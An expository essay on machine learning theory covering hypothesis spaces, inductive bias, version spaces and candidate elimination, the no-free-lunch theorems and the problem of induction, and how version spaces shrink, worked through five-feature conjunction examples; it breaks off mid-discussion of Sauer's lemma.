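# Hypothesis spaces and the trade-off between training data and inductive bias

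## What are a hypothesis space, a training set and an inductive bias?

In machine learning, to generalise is to use examples with known answers to predict the answers for new cases. A spam filter learns from a training set of, say, a few thousand messages that people have already sorted, and then has to sort new ones. Many rules would sort the training set correctly but disagree about the next message. The set of rules the program can choose from is its hypothesis space. Its inductive bias is whatever leads it to choose one rule that agrees with the examples over another. Examples and bias both narrow the set of candidate rules, so within limits a designer can use fewer examples by building in more bias, or less bias by supplying more examples. Statistics and computer science study where those limits lie, which is also an old question in the philosophy of induction.

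### Instances, hypotheses and errors

An instance is an input, and its label is the correct answer that the learner must predict. In an example from *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), an instance is a pair of numbers for a mango's colour and softness, and the label records whether the mango was good. The target function is the true rule from instances to labels, which the learner tries to find. A hypothesis is any candidate for that rule. In the mango example, a hypothesis labels every mango in some region of the colour-softness square as good.

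A training set is a finite list of instances with their labels. The learner's hypothesis space, usually written H, contains every hypothesis the learner can return. The designer normally fixes it by choosing a form for the hypotheses, such as straight-line boundaries or neural networks of a certain shape. Other authors write "model" or "classifier" for a hypothesis, and "model class" or "concept class" for the hypothesis space.

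The training error of a hypothesis h is the fraction of training examples it mislabels. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new case, P[h(X) ≠ Y], where X is the new instance and Y its label. A learner can compute the training error but not the true error, which depends on cases outside the training set.

The true error is well defined only if the new cases come from a definite source. The standard assumption is that the training examples and the new cases are all drawn independently from a single fixed probability distribution, which the learner doesn't know. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. If the stall changes its supplier after the buyer has tasted twenty mangoes, the assumption fails, and a rule with no training error may do badly on the next crate. Even when the assumption holds, it only relates the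 new cases to the old ones and doesn't determine which hypothesis to choose.

If the labels contain no mistakes, a hypothesis fits the training set when it labels every example correctly. The version space is the set of hypotheses in H that fit. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the term in *Version Spaces* (1977), which presented a method for finding every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative examples. The paper also discussed the method's use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Mitchell developed the idea further in a 1982 article. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026), a paper in learning theory, still uses the same definition.

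### An example with five features

Suppose an instance has five features, each either 1 or 0. There are 2^5 = 32 possible instances, from 00000 to 11111. A function can label each of the 32 instances positive or negative, so there are 2^32 possible functions, a little under 4.3 billion.

The learner in this example considers only conjunctions, which are rules that require particular values for some features and ignore the others. A conjunction can require each of the five features to be 1, require it to be 0, or ignore it, so there are 3^5 = 243 hypotheses, about one in every 17.7 million of the possible functions. We can write a conjunction as a string with question marks for the ignored features. The target function is "feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is 0", or 10???, which labels 8 of the 32 instances positive.

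The first training example is 10110, with a positive label. A conjunction fits it only if every value it requires matches 10110, so each feature now has two options, the example's value or a question mark. The version space shrinks from 243 hypotheses to 2^5 = 32.

The second example, 10001, is also positive. It differs from 10110 in features 3, 4 and 5, so a conjunction that requires a particular value for any of those features cannot label both examples positive. A consistent hypothesis can therefore constrain only features 1 and 2, which leaves 2^2 = 4 hypotheses: 10???, 1????, ?0??? and ?????. The last labels every instance positive.

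The third example, 11110, is negative. It rules out the hypotheses 1???? and ?????, which both label it positive. The two remaining hypotheses, 10??? and ?0???, require feature 2 to be 0.

The fourth example, 00110, is also negative. The hypothesis ?0??? labels it positive, so the learner discards that hypothesis, and only 10??? remains in the version space. The learner has identified the target from four of the 32 instances and can label the 28 it has not seen, 6 as positive and 22 as negative.

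These four examples are unusually helpful because someone who knew the target picked them. Learning the target from random examples would usually take more of them, because many would rule out no further hypotheses. For instance, after the first two examples, a third positive example couldn't rule out any hypotheses, because all four that remain label every instance beginning with 10 as positive.

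### How candidate elimination stores a version space

A program can find a version space by listing all the hypotheses and removing those that contradict the training data. This is easy with 243 hypotheses, but forty binary features give 3^40 conjunctions, more than 10^19, which is too many to list. Mitchell's method, candidate elimination, avoids the list by storing only the most specific and most general hypotheses in the version space.

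The algorithm orders hypotheses by generality. One hypothesis is more general than another if it labels positive every instance that the other does, and at least one more. So ?0??? is more general than 10???, but 1???? and ?0??? are not comparable, since each covers instances that the other doesn't. The algorithm keeps two sets: S, the most specific hypotheses that fit the training data, and G, the most general ones that do. The version space consists of the hypotheses in S, those in G and all those between them.

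To prove this, take a hypothesis h that lies between a member s of S and a member g of G. Since s covers every positive example and h is at least as general as s, h covers them too. Since g covers no negative example and is at least as general as h, h covers none either. So h fits. Conversely, suppose h fits and the hypothesis space is finite. If we keep replacing h with a more general hypothesis that fits until there are no more, we end at a member of G. Doing the same with more specific hypotheses ends at a member of S, so h lies between a member of S and a member of G.

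A positive example can make S more general, and a negative one can make G more specific. In the five-feature example, S starts as the rule that labels nothing positive. That rule is not among the 243, and the first positive example removes it. G starts as ?????.

| Example | Label | S | G | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | nothing is positive | ????? | 243 |
| 10110 | positive | 10110 | ????? | 32 |
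| 10001 | positive | 10??? | ????? | 4 |
| 11110 | negative | 10??? | ?0??? | 2 |
| 00110 | negative | 10??? | 10??? | 1 |

At the third example the algorithm has to narrow ????? just enough to exclude 11110. It can do that by fixing one position, in five ways: 0????, ?0???, ??0??, ???0? and ????1. It keeps only ?0???, which is more general than 10???, the member of S. Each of the other four would exclude a positive example already seen. The algorithm never needs to revisit old examples, because S summarises the positive ones and G the negative ones. The search ends when S and G contain the same single hypothesis.

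G often has several members. If the negative example 11000 had come straight after 10110, G would have held ?0???, ??1?? and ???1?. The textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (Mitchell, 1997) works through a larger case, in which a learner uses six attributes of a day to predict whether someone will enjoy a water sport. There are 96 possible days and 973 distinct hypotheses, including the one that rejects every day. After four training examples, six hypotheses remain, which the algorithm stores as one member of S and two of G.

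### Restriction and preference

The learner labelled the other 28 instances as it did because of the decision to consider only conjunctions; the four examples were also consistent with other labels. That decision is an inductive bias. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and Desjardins, 1995) quotes Mitchell's broad 1980 definition of bias: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the instances. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses the term similarly, for the structural assumptions on which any such inference depends.

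Mitchell's textbook defines a learner's inductive bias more strictly, as a minimal set of assumptions from which the learner's answer follows logically, given the training set and the description of a new instance. For example, if a learner answers only when the whole version space agrees, its bias is the single assumption that the target is in H. If that assumption holds and the training labels are correct, the target is also in the version space, so any label that all the members agree on is the target's label too.

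An inductive bias can be a restriction, which leaves hypotheses out of the space, or a preference, which ranks or weights the hypotheses in it. The learner above has a restriction, since its space leaves out every function that is not a conjunction. Poole and Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, illustrates preference with decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about the features. A decision tree can represent any function of binary features, so no function is excluded, and the bias lies in favouring small trees over large ones. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls preferences of this kind soft inductive biases. A preference can also be an unintended side effect of the order in which the program searches, which is why Gordon and Desjardins speak of procedural bias.

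The five-feature example shows the two forms at work together if one stops after the second example, with four hypotheses left. A learner that merely memorises can answer for the two instances it has seen. A learner that restricts itself to conjunctions and waits for unanimity can answer for all eight instances that begin with 10, and for no others. Add a preference for the most specific hypothesis and the learner picks 10???, which gives it an answer for all 32. (This last learner is Find-S in Mitchell's textbook, which ranks the three from the weakest bias to the strongest.)

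A stronger bias lets a learner classify more instances, but it does not ensure that the classifications are correct. All four remaining hypotheses have a training error of zero. If the source produces the 32 instances with equal probability, their true errors are 0 for 10???, 1/4 for 1???? and for ?0???, and 3/4 for ?????. A learner that preferred the most general hypothesis instead of the most specific would therefore be wrong three times in four, given the same training examples. Gordon and Desjardins distinguish the strength of a restriction from its correctness. A restriction is strong if it leaves a small space, and correct if that space contains the target. The restriction to conjunctions is strong, but whether it is correct depends on the task. It is incorrect for the target "features 1 and 2 are equal", and three examples are enough to show this, because no conjunction fits 11000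 and 00000 as positive and 10000 as negative.

### Two meanings of "hypothesis space"

So far H has been the learner's own set. Some authors use "hypothesis space" for a much wider set, against which they compare learners or tasks. In *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the hypothesis space is a mathematical tool for studying the task. It is ideally large enough to contain every model class that someone might reasonably use for the task, and the learner's model class is a subset of it. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019), the hypothesis space can be either one class, such as decision trees of a given depth, or a "meta-hypothesis space" that pools several classes.

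The narrow and wide readings give different counts. In the five-feature example, one of the 243 hypotheses in the learner's own space fits all four examples, whereas 2^28 of the 2^32 functions in the widest reference set do, or one in sixteen. A statement about the share of hypotheses that fit is therefore meaningful only if the writer names the set. The choice of conjunctions also counts as inductive bias on the wide reading. On the narrow reading, that choice is made before the counting starts, and a reader who sees only the 243 hypotheses can easily overlook it.

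### What "fits" means when labels contain mistakes

If a learner requires hypotheses to fit every example exactly, one wrong label can make it discard the target. Suppose someone records the second example, 10001, as negative by mistake. The learner then discards the four hypotheses that label both 10110 and 10001 positive, including the target. After all four examples, seven hypotheses remain, all of them too narrow (101??, for example), but the learner needs more data to detect a problem. A positive 10101 leaves only 101??, and a positive 10011 then empties the version space. Mitchell points out in his textbook that an empty version space looks the same whether a label was wrong or the target was never in H.

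One response is to change the method. Hirsh (1994), in *Generalizing Version Spaces*, replaced candidate elimination with the intersection of separate version spaces, which allowed for inconsistent data. The more common response is to loosen the definition, so that a hypothesis fits if its error on the training set stays below a fixed threshold. Boopathy and colleagues define fit this way, though they set the threshold to zero for most of their analysis. Semenova and colleagues instead use a Rashomon set, which contains every hypothesis whose average loss on the training set is within a chosen margin of the lowest in the space. If the labels are so noisy that even the best hypothesis makes many mistakes, a fixed threshold may exclude every hypothesis, while the Rashomon set always contains at least the best one.

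With the mislabelled example in the training set, allowing one mistake in four lets the target fit again, but 173 of the 243 conjunctions now count as fitting. Semenova and colleagues' *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) calls this share the Rashomon ratio, here about 71 per cent. The ratio is so high because one mistake is a quarter of a training set of four. With several thousand examples in which every instance appeared often and only a few labels were wrong, each incorrect conjunction would make many mistakes, and a threshold slightly above the noise rate would single out the target.

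## Why can the data alone never settle the next case?

The learner that considered only conjunctions could label 28 instances it had never seen because its designer had ruled out every other kind of rule. In 1980 Mitchell asked what would happen if the designer ruled out nothing, and concluded that the learner could never generalize beyond its training examples.

### Learning with every function allowed

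If the learner's hypothesis space contains all 2^32 functions of the five features, 2^28 of them, about 268 million, fit the four correctly labelled examples.

The training examples don't include 10111, so a function can fit them whichever label it gives that instance. Each fitting function that labels 10111 positive therefore has a counterpart that labels it negative and agrees with it everywhere else. These pairs make up the whole version space, so exactly half of its members, 2^27, label 10111 positive. The same argument applies to each of the other 27 unseen instances.

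A learner that answers only when all the fitting functions agree can then answer only for the four instances in its training set. Taking a vote doesn't help, because the fitting functions split evenly on every other instance. The learner does no better than a lookup table, and more examples only add entries to the table. Even after 31 of the 32 instances, two functions still fit, and they disagree about the last one.

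The learner could still pick one of the functions that fit the examples. But if fit is its only reason for choosing, it has no reason to expect better results than from flipping a coin. The function it picks gets all 28 unseen instances right for exactly one of the 2^28 targets that agree with the examples, and at least 21 right for about one target in 160.

Ebtekar and colleagues count the functions that fit the data in the general case. With n instances, k possible labels and m instances already observed, k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. At any unobserved instance, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions, or one in k, give each label. Holding back some examples as a test does not help. Statisticians who draw fitting functions at random until one also does well on the held-back examples will have to reject a great many, and the function they keep will still give random labels to every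 instance outside the observed and held-back sets.

### Two small spaces with opposite predictions

Ebtekar and colleagues consider functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same 19 numbers, with arithmetic that wraps round to 0 after 18. The task is to predict f(0) after observing that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these observations, and they split equally among the 19 possible values of f(0), with 19^15 functions for each.

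The natural guess is f₁(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. The function f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, because the added product is zero at the three observed points. It gives f(0) = 9 and disagrees with f₁ at all 16 unobserved numbers.

The size of the hypothesis space gives no reason to prefer f₁ to f₂, because each belongs to a space of 361 functions. f₁ is one of the straight lines a₁x + a₀, and f₂ is one of the cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Although f₂ is also one of the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, enough for some to fit by luck, the space of 361 cubics passes the same test as the space of lines. In either space, two of the observations leave a single function, and the third agrees with it. A learner that starts with the lines therefore answers 0, and one that starts with the 361 cubics answers 9.

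Ebtekar and colleagues built the second space with the data in view, whereas learning theory's guarantees require a learner to fix its space before seeing the data. But a learner could have fixed the second space in advance, and its guarantee would then be as good as the first's. The second space is the first with x³ − 4x² added to every member, and Sutherland (2024), one of the same three researchers, points out in the lecture notes *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* that adding one fixed function to every hypothesis leaves a standard measure of a space's complexity unchanged. Learning theory therefore gives a reason to choose a small space but doesn't determine which one.

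The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same difficulty in 1954 with an invented word. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" lead to different predictions for emeralds first examined after the date. Goodman argued that the date in its definition is not a reason to reject "grue", because people who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

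Both go back to David Hume's eighteenth-century argument about induction. Hume argued that any inference from past cases to new ones relies on the principle that nature is uniform. We can't establish this principle by logic, because supposing that nature will change involves no contradiction. We can't establish it from experience either, because arguing from past uniformity to future uniformity already assumes the principle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, compare the first half of this argument with the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of impossibility results from machine learning. These theorems come in two main kinds, which people often treat as one.

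### Wolpert's average over all targets

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) counts errors only on instances outside the training set. It proves that, loosely speaking, for any two learners A and B, A has the lower expected error on as many targets as B does. With two labels, every learner is wrong half the time when averaged over all targets with equal weight. Cullen Schaffer published a version of this result in 1994 as a "conservation law" for generalisation.

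Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the idea with someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. The table compares two of these rules. Both predict T on the first day. After that, one predicts that today will be like yesterday, and the other predicts the opposite.

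| History | Mistakes if today repeats yesterday | Mistakes if today reverses yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and only errors in the remaining one. The same is true of the other 126 rules, including the one that always predicts T.

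Wolpert applied the theorem to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learners. The user holds back part of the training data, trains each learner on the rest, and keeps the one that does best on the held-back part. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that does worst. By the theorem, the two procedures perform equally well on average.

The tie depends on how one scores errors. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that with squared error, for example, some learners have an advantage without any assumption about the target. With labels 0 and 1, a learner that always predicts 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 on every instance, whereas one that predicts either 0 or 1 each time averages 1/2 over all targets. The first learner gains its advantage entirely by hedging, without learning anything from the data.

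### A hard target for every learner

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a theorem that does not average over targets. For any learner, and any number of examples smaller than half the number of possible instances, there is a source of examples for which some function has a true error of zero. On that source, the learner has a probability of at least 1/7 of returning a hypothesis with a true error of at least 1/8.

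To prove it, choose 2m instances and let the source produce each with equal probability. A training set of m examples covers at most half of them, so a new instance is unseen with probability at least 1/2. Suppose a fair coin toss decides each label. Whatever its method, the learner is wrong on an unseen instance with probability 1/2, so its expected error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This expected error is an average over all 2^(2m) ways of labelling the instances, and an average can't exceed its largest term. At least one labelling, the hard target, must therefore give the learner an expected error of 1/4 or more.

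The other two constants follow from the 1/4. If the error reached 1/8 with a probability below 1/7, its mean would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) presents the theorem in a form that a computer can check.

The lower bound on expected error rises as the examples cover less of the space. If there are k times as many instances as examples, the learner's expected error on some target is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). With 4 examples and 32 instances, k = 8 and the bound is 7/16, close to the 1/2 expected from guessing.

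The hard target depends on the learner and on the number of examples. Sutherland notes that there may be no single target that the learner fails on however much data it gets. Another learner, whose hypothesis space contained only the hard target, would get every instance right with no examples at all. In this theorem the average over labellings is only a step in the proof, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which targets are likely. That also makes it weaker than Wolpert's conclusion, since a learner can fail on one target and still succeed on every task that anyone cares about.

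### Objections to the uniform average

Giving all targets equal weight is a strong assumption. It makes each unseen label an independent coin toss, so no amount of data can help predict it. Bharat Rao and colleagues made this objection in 1995, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount, and called the result "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". On this view, Wolpert's theorem only restates the assumption that all targets have equal weight.

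There is also evidence that real targets are not uniformly random. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measured structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Almost all random lists of labels are incompressible, and at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the list. They trained neural networks on real tables and image collections and used them to compress the labels. The labels for most of the tables and for the image collections compressed well, even counting the bits needed to describe the network, which would almost never happen if the labels were uniformly random.

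Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that the uniform average was a tool for proving things about other distributions and was never meant as a description of the world. Writing about search algorithms, for which there is a parallel theorem, Wolpert argues that one has to show that real problems are non-uniform in a way that suits the algorithm, not merely that they are non-uniform. In the example of the 19 numbers, a world in which every target had the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ would be extremely structured, but a learner that favoured straight lines would do badly in it.

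Wolpert's earlier work goes further and treats the uniform case as typical, because as many possible weightings of targets favour A over B as favour B over A. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this makes the same assumption one level up, by treating all weightings as equally likely. In their view, Wolpert needs to justify the uniform weighting before anyone else has to justify a different one. They also doubt that it means much to assign probabilities to whole learning problems, as if they were drawn at random.

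I think the critics are right that nobody has shown that all learners are equally good in the world we live in, and the evidence of structure in it suggests that they aren't. But that evidence comes from past data, and using it to predict the next task is circular in the way Hume described, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past.

Baxter (1999) raised a separate objection to how Wolpert counted errors, arguing that the theorem applies only where training data and test data never overlap, and that such cases matter little in machine learning. Whether test data can include training instances makes a difference in the five-feature example, because a learner that has memorised four of the 32 instances will sometimes meet them again. It hardly matters when there are many instances. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that with 40 binary features, equally likely instances and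 fewer than a million examples, the two ways of measuring error differ on average by less than about one in a million.

### Justification relative to a hypothesis space

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own answer starts from what a learning algorithm is. The no-free-lunch theorems treat a learner as a function that takes in data and returns a hypothesis, but many standard methods also need a second input. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, searches a hypothesis space that the user must supply and returns the hypothesis with the fewest training errors.

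Suppose the user supplies a finite space F and n examples drawn independently from one source. Whatever the source, the hypothesis with the fewest training errors has an expected true error at most √(ln|F| / 2n) above that of the best hypothesis in F. With the 243 conjunctions and 1,000 examples, this margin is about 0.05. The hypothesis with the most training errors has an expected true error within the same margin of the worst hypothesis in F. So for a given space, there is a mathematical reason to minimise training errors instead of maximising them, and it doesn't depend on which targets are likely.

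Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, by which the two methods tie on average. With 40 binary features, equally likely instances, a space of a million hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the margin is about 0.026. If all targets have equal weight, the minimising method has an average error of 1/2, so even the best of the million hypotheses must average at least about 0.47. By the same reasoning, the worst averages at most about 0.53. The two methods tie because, averaged over all targets, even the best hypothesis in the space predicts little better than chance.

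Wolpert also objects that guarantees of this type take the target as given and average over the training sets it might produce, whereas a real user has one training set and doesn't know the target. Bayesian and other statisticians have long disagreed about this, and the no-free-lunch theorems don't resolve the dispute.

Even with the guarantee, the method will reliably find a poor hypothesis if no conjunction comes close to the target. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that a method can be justified relative to a hypothesis space, but that no space has an absolute justification that would make it work well in every situation. The user's reasons for choosing a space have to come from somewhere else, often from an earlier inference with its own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that tracing these assumptions back soon leads out of machine learning and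 to Hume's problem of induction.

They still see an advantage in making the assumptions local. They draw on the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, who hold that every induction needs some assumption, but that there is no single assumption, such as the uniformity of nature, that all inductions need. A mango buyer who assumes that good fruit occupies one region of the colour-softness square can discuss that assumption with people who know about mangoes, whereas nobody could have a similar discussion about whether the universe as a whole favours learning.

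Separating the learning method from the hypothesis space works less well for neural networks. Their hypothesis spaces are so large that choosing one introduces little bias, and much of the bias seems to come from the training procedure.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that no learner can succeed on every task on which some learner succeeds. They also show that we cannot prove from mathematics alone that a learner with a particular hypothesis space will do well on the next task. Taking the bias from earlier tasks doesn't avoid these limits, because Ebtekar and colleagues' count applies to that step too.

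Some learners can still be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot about predicting endless sequences of binary outcomes. For each computable predictor of the types Belot considers, another succeeds in all the same cases and in others too, so none is best.

One bias can serve many real tasks if they have structure in common, so the theorems don't prove that each task needs a specially designed bias, although people often cite them as proof of this. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into images, and found that networks designed for vision generalised on them too. A preference for targets with short programs, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, would be an even more general bias.

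The amount of bias a learner needs also depends on how likely each instance is. Forty binary features give about a trillion possible instances, so almost any training set covers less than half of them, as the textbook theorem requires. But the proof also assumes that every instance is equally likely, and in real sources some are usually more likely than others. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for sources with a limit on their Rényi entropy, a measure of unevenness that is low when a few instances account for most of the probability. If the same thousand messages made up nearly all of someone's mail, a spam filter that had only memorised them would seldom be wrong.

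## How fast does the set of fitting hypotheses shrink as examples arrive?

Each training example removes from the hypothesis space the hypotheses that mislabel it. Suppose that the labels are correct and the examples are drawn independently from one source. A hypothesis with true error e mislabels each example with probability e, so it still fits after m examples with probability (1 − e)^m. For an error of 0.1, this probability is 35 per cent after 10 examples and 12 per cent after 20. For an error of 0.4, it is 0.6 per cent after 10 and 0.004 per cent after 20.

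After 20 examples, the hypothesis with an error of 0.1 is about 3,300 times as likely to remain as the other. Even if a space began with a thousand of the worse hypotheses for each better one, the better ones would then outnumber the worse by about three to one.

The five-feature example shows the same thing for a whole space. Suppose the target is 10??? and the source produces each of the 32 instances with equal probability. The table shows how many of the 243 conjunctions still fit, on average, after random examples.

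| True error | Before any examples | After 8 | After 16 | After 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 6 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| 3/16 or 7/32 | 20 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 1/4 | 54 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 9/32 to 3/8 | 138 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| 1/2 or 3/4 | 24 | 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Total | 243 | 17.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Four random examples leave 59 conjunctions on average, whereas the four hand-picked ones left only the target.

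A version space can shrink a lot without its predictions improving. If all 2^32 functions are allowed, 16 different instances shrink it by a factor of 65,536 but don't improve the predictions for the other instances. The space of conjunctions can shrink by a factor of at most 243. But before any examples arrive, a third of the conjunctions have a true error of 1/4 or less, compared with about 0.35 per cent of all functions.

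### How the starting mixture fixes the learning curve

A learning curve gives a learner's error or accuracy as a function of the number of training examples. *Exhaustive Learning* (Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues, 1990) showed that for a learner that picks at random among the hypotheses that fit its examples, the whole curve depends only on the distribution of accuracies across the hypothesis space before training. The hypotheses were settings of a neural network's numerical weights, so a function that many settings produce counts for more in the distribution.

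Hertz, Krogh and Palmer (1991), in *Introduction to the Theory of Neural Computation*, set out the derivation. Let g be a hypothesis's accuracy, which is one minus its true error, and let ρ(g) be the share of the space with accuracy g before training. A hypothesis survives m examples with probability g^m, so after m examples the share with accuracy g is proportional to g^m ρ(g). The average accuracy of a fitting hypothesis is then

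G(m) = ∫ g^(m+1) ρ(g) dg / ∫ g^m ρ(g) dg.

The share of the version space that a hypothesis occupies is a ratio, and the derivation's only approximation is to replace the average of this ratio over training sets with the ratio of the two averages. This is accurate if the size of the version space hardly depends on which examples are drawn, a property that physicists call self-averaging. The approximation can fail in small spaces. Suppose a space contains only the target and one wrong hypothesis, which has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. If it survives, it makes up half of the version space, so its average share is 5 per cent, whereas the formula gives 9 per cent.

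Two starting mixtures of hypotheses show how much the curve can vary. In the first, one hypothesis in a million is perfect and the rest have an error of 1/2, the same as random guessing. In the second, the errors are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Both have an average error of 1/2 before training.

| Examples | Mean error, one perfect hypothesis in a million | Mean error, errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
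| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.4995 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 0.059 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.045 |
| 25 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
| 30 | 0.0005 | 0.031 |

In the first case, each example halves the number of guessing hypotheses on average. Since 2^20 is about a million, it takes 20 examples to reduce them to about the same weight as the perfect one. The error barely changes before that point and is almost zero soon afterwards. In the second case, the integral gives a mean error of exactly 1/(m + 2) after m examples. This error starts falling with the first example, but some slightly wrong hypotheses always still fit the examples.

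The difference comes from the most accurate hypotheses in the mixture. If there is a gap between the perfect hypotheses and the next best, the mean error eventually falls exponentially. If the errors run continuously down to zero, the mean error falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples, with a constant that depends on how rare the good hypotheses are. For example, if the share of hypotheses with an error below e is e^d, the formula gives a mean error of d/(m + d + 1). Reaching an error of 1 per cent then takes 98 examples when d = 1 and 989 when d = 10.

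The formula is hard to use for prediction because it requires knowing the starting mixture. Schwartz and colleagues estimated this mixture for small networks with 9 to 11 binary inputs, for the task of deciding whether the 1s in the input form two or more separate clumps. Hertz and colleagues report that the predicted curve had the same shape as the directly calculated one, including the exponential final approach, although errors in the estimated mixture made the numbers differ. They also point out that real training follows a path through the weight settings and may favour some regions over others, rather than picking a fitting hypothesis at random.

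Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, looked for exponential and 1/m learning curves, where m is the number of training examples, in networks trained in the ordinary way. One task was to decide whether more than half of 50 binary inputs were 1. The other was to decide whether 50 inputs, each anywhere between 0 and 1, summed to more than 25. They trained 20 networks at each training-set size from 40 to 500. The error fell exponentially with binary inputs and in proportion to 1/m with continuous ones. Harder versions of the two tasks gave similar results, though the evidence for an exponential was weaker.

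This agrees with the theory's two shapes, but perhaps not with its explanation. Cohn and Tesauro found preliminary evidence that the binary task has no gap near perfect accuracy. They suggested that training might tend to avoid the nearly perfect solutions, which would have the same effect as a gap. If it doesn't, either the theory doesn't apply to this kind of training or something else produces the exponential.

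### Measuring the shrinkage in bits

Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*, connect the shrinkage of the version space with the learner's mistakes. They start from a prior, a weighting of the hypotheses fixed before the data arrive, and assume at first that the target is drawn at random from it. The volume of the version space is the total prior weight of the hypotheses in it. When a new label arrives, the volume ratio is the new volume divided by the old one. The information gained, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, so a label that halves the volume gives one bit.

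The volume ratio also gives the probability of a mistake when a learner predicts by drawing one fitting hypothesis at random, in proportion to its prior weight. The ratio X is the share of the current volume that will remain after the true label arrives, which is the share held by fitting hypotheses that agree with that label. The draw therefore gives the right label with probability X and the wrong one with probability 1 − X.

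In the five-feature example, the first two examples left four conjunctions: 10???, 1????, ?0??? and ?????. If the prior gives them equal weight, the number the learner can expect to rule out with the next instance depends on that instance's first two features.

| Next instance begins with | Hypotheses labelling it positive | Expected information | Probability of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 of 4 | 0 bits | 0 |
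| 01 | 1 of 4 | 0.81 bits | 3/8 |
| 11 or 00 | 2 of 4 | 1 bit | 1/2 |

The probability of a mistake is never more than half the expected information. If the fitting hypotheses split into shares p and 1 − p, the probability of a mistake is 2p(1 − p) and the expected information is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A version space therefore shrinks fastest when the learner is least able to predict the labels, and new labels provide little information once the learner predicts well. If the space contains all 2^32 functions with equal weights, the label of each new instance provides one bit, the most a yes-or-no label can provide on average, and the learner is wrong half the time.

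The total information gained limits the total number of mistakes. The volume after m examples is the product of the m volume ratios, so the information gains add up to minus the logarithm of the final volume. With 243 equally weighted conjunctions, the gains total at most log₂ 243, or 7.9 bits. The learner therefore makes at most four mistakes on average, no matter how many instances it labels or in what order.

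That average covers all possible targets, but a similar limit holds for each one separately. Since 1 − X is never more than ln(1/X), the expected number of mistakes on any particular conjunction is at most ln 243, about 5.5. Haussler and colleagues use the same inequality to limit the expected mistakes of a learner with the wrong prior. That limit grows with the distance between the learner's prior and the true one, so the learner can make many more mistakes on a target to which its prior gives little weight.

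### How Sauer's lemma limits the total

When a space is infinite, such as the set of all straight-line boundaries, we can count the different labellings it can produce on the m training instances instead of counting its hypotheses. This works because two hypotheses that give all m instances the same labels are indistinguishable on that data. The total information from the labels, in bits, is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings.

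Without any restriction, m instances have 2^m labellings, so the limit is m bits, which rules nothing out. Sauer's lemma, which several mathematicians proved independently around 1970, shows that many spaces produce far fewer. Let d be the size of the largest set of instances that the space can label in every possible way, known as its VC dimension. Then the number of labellings of m instances is at most

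C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m.

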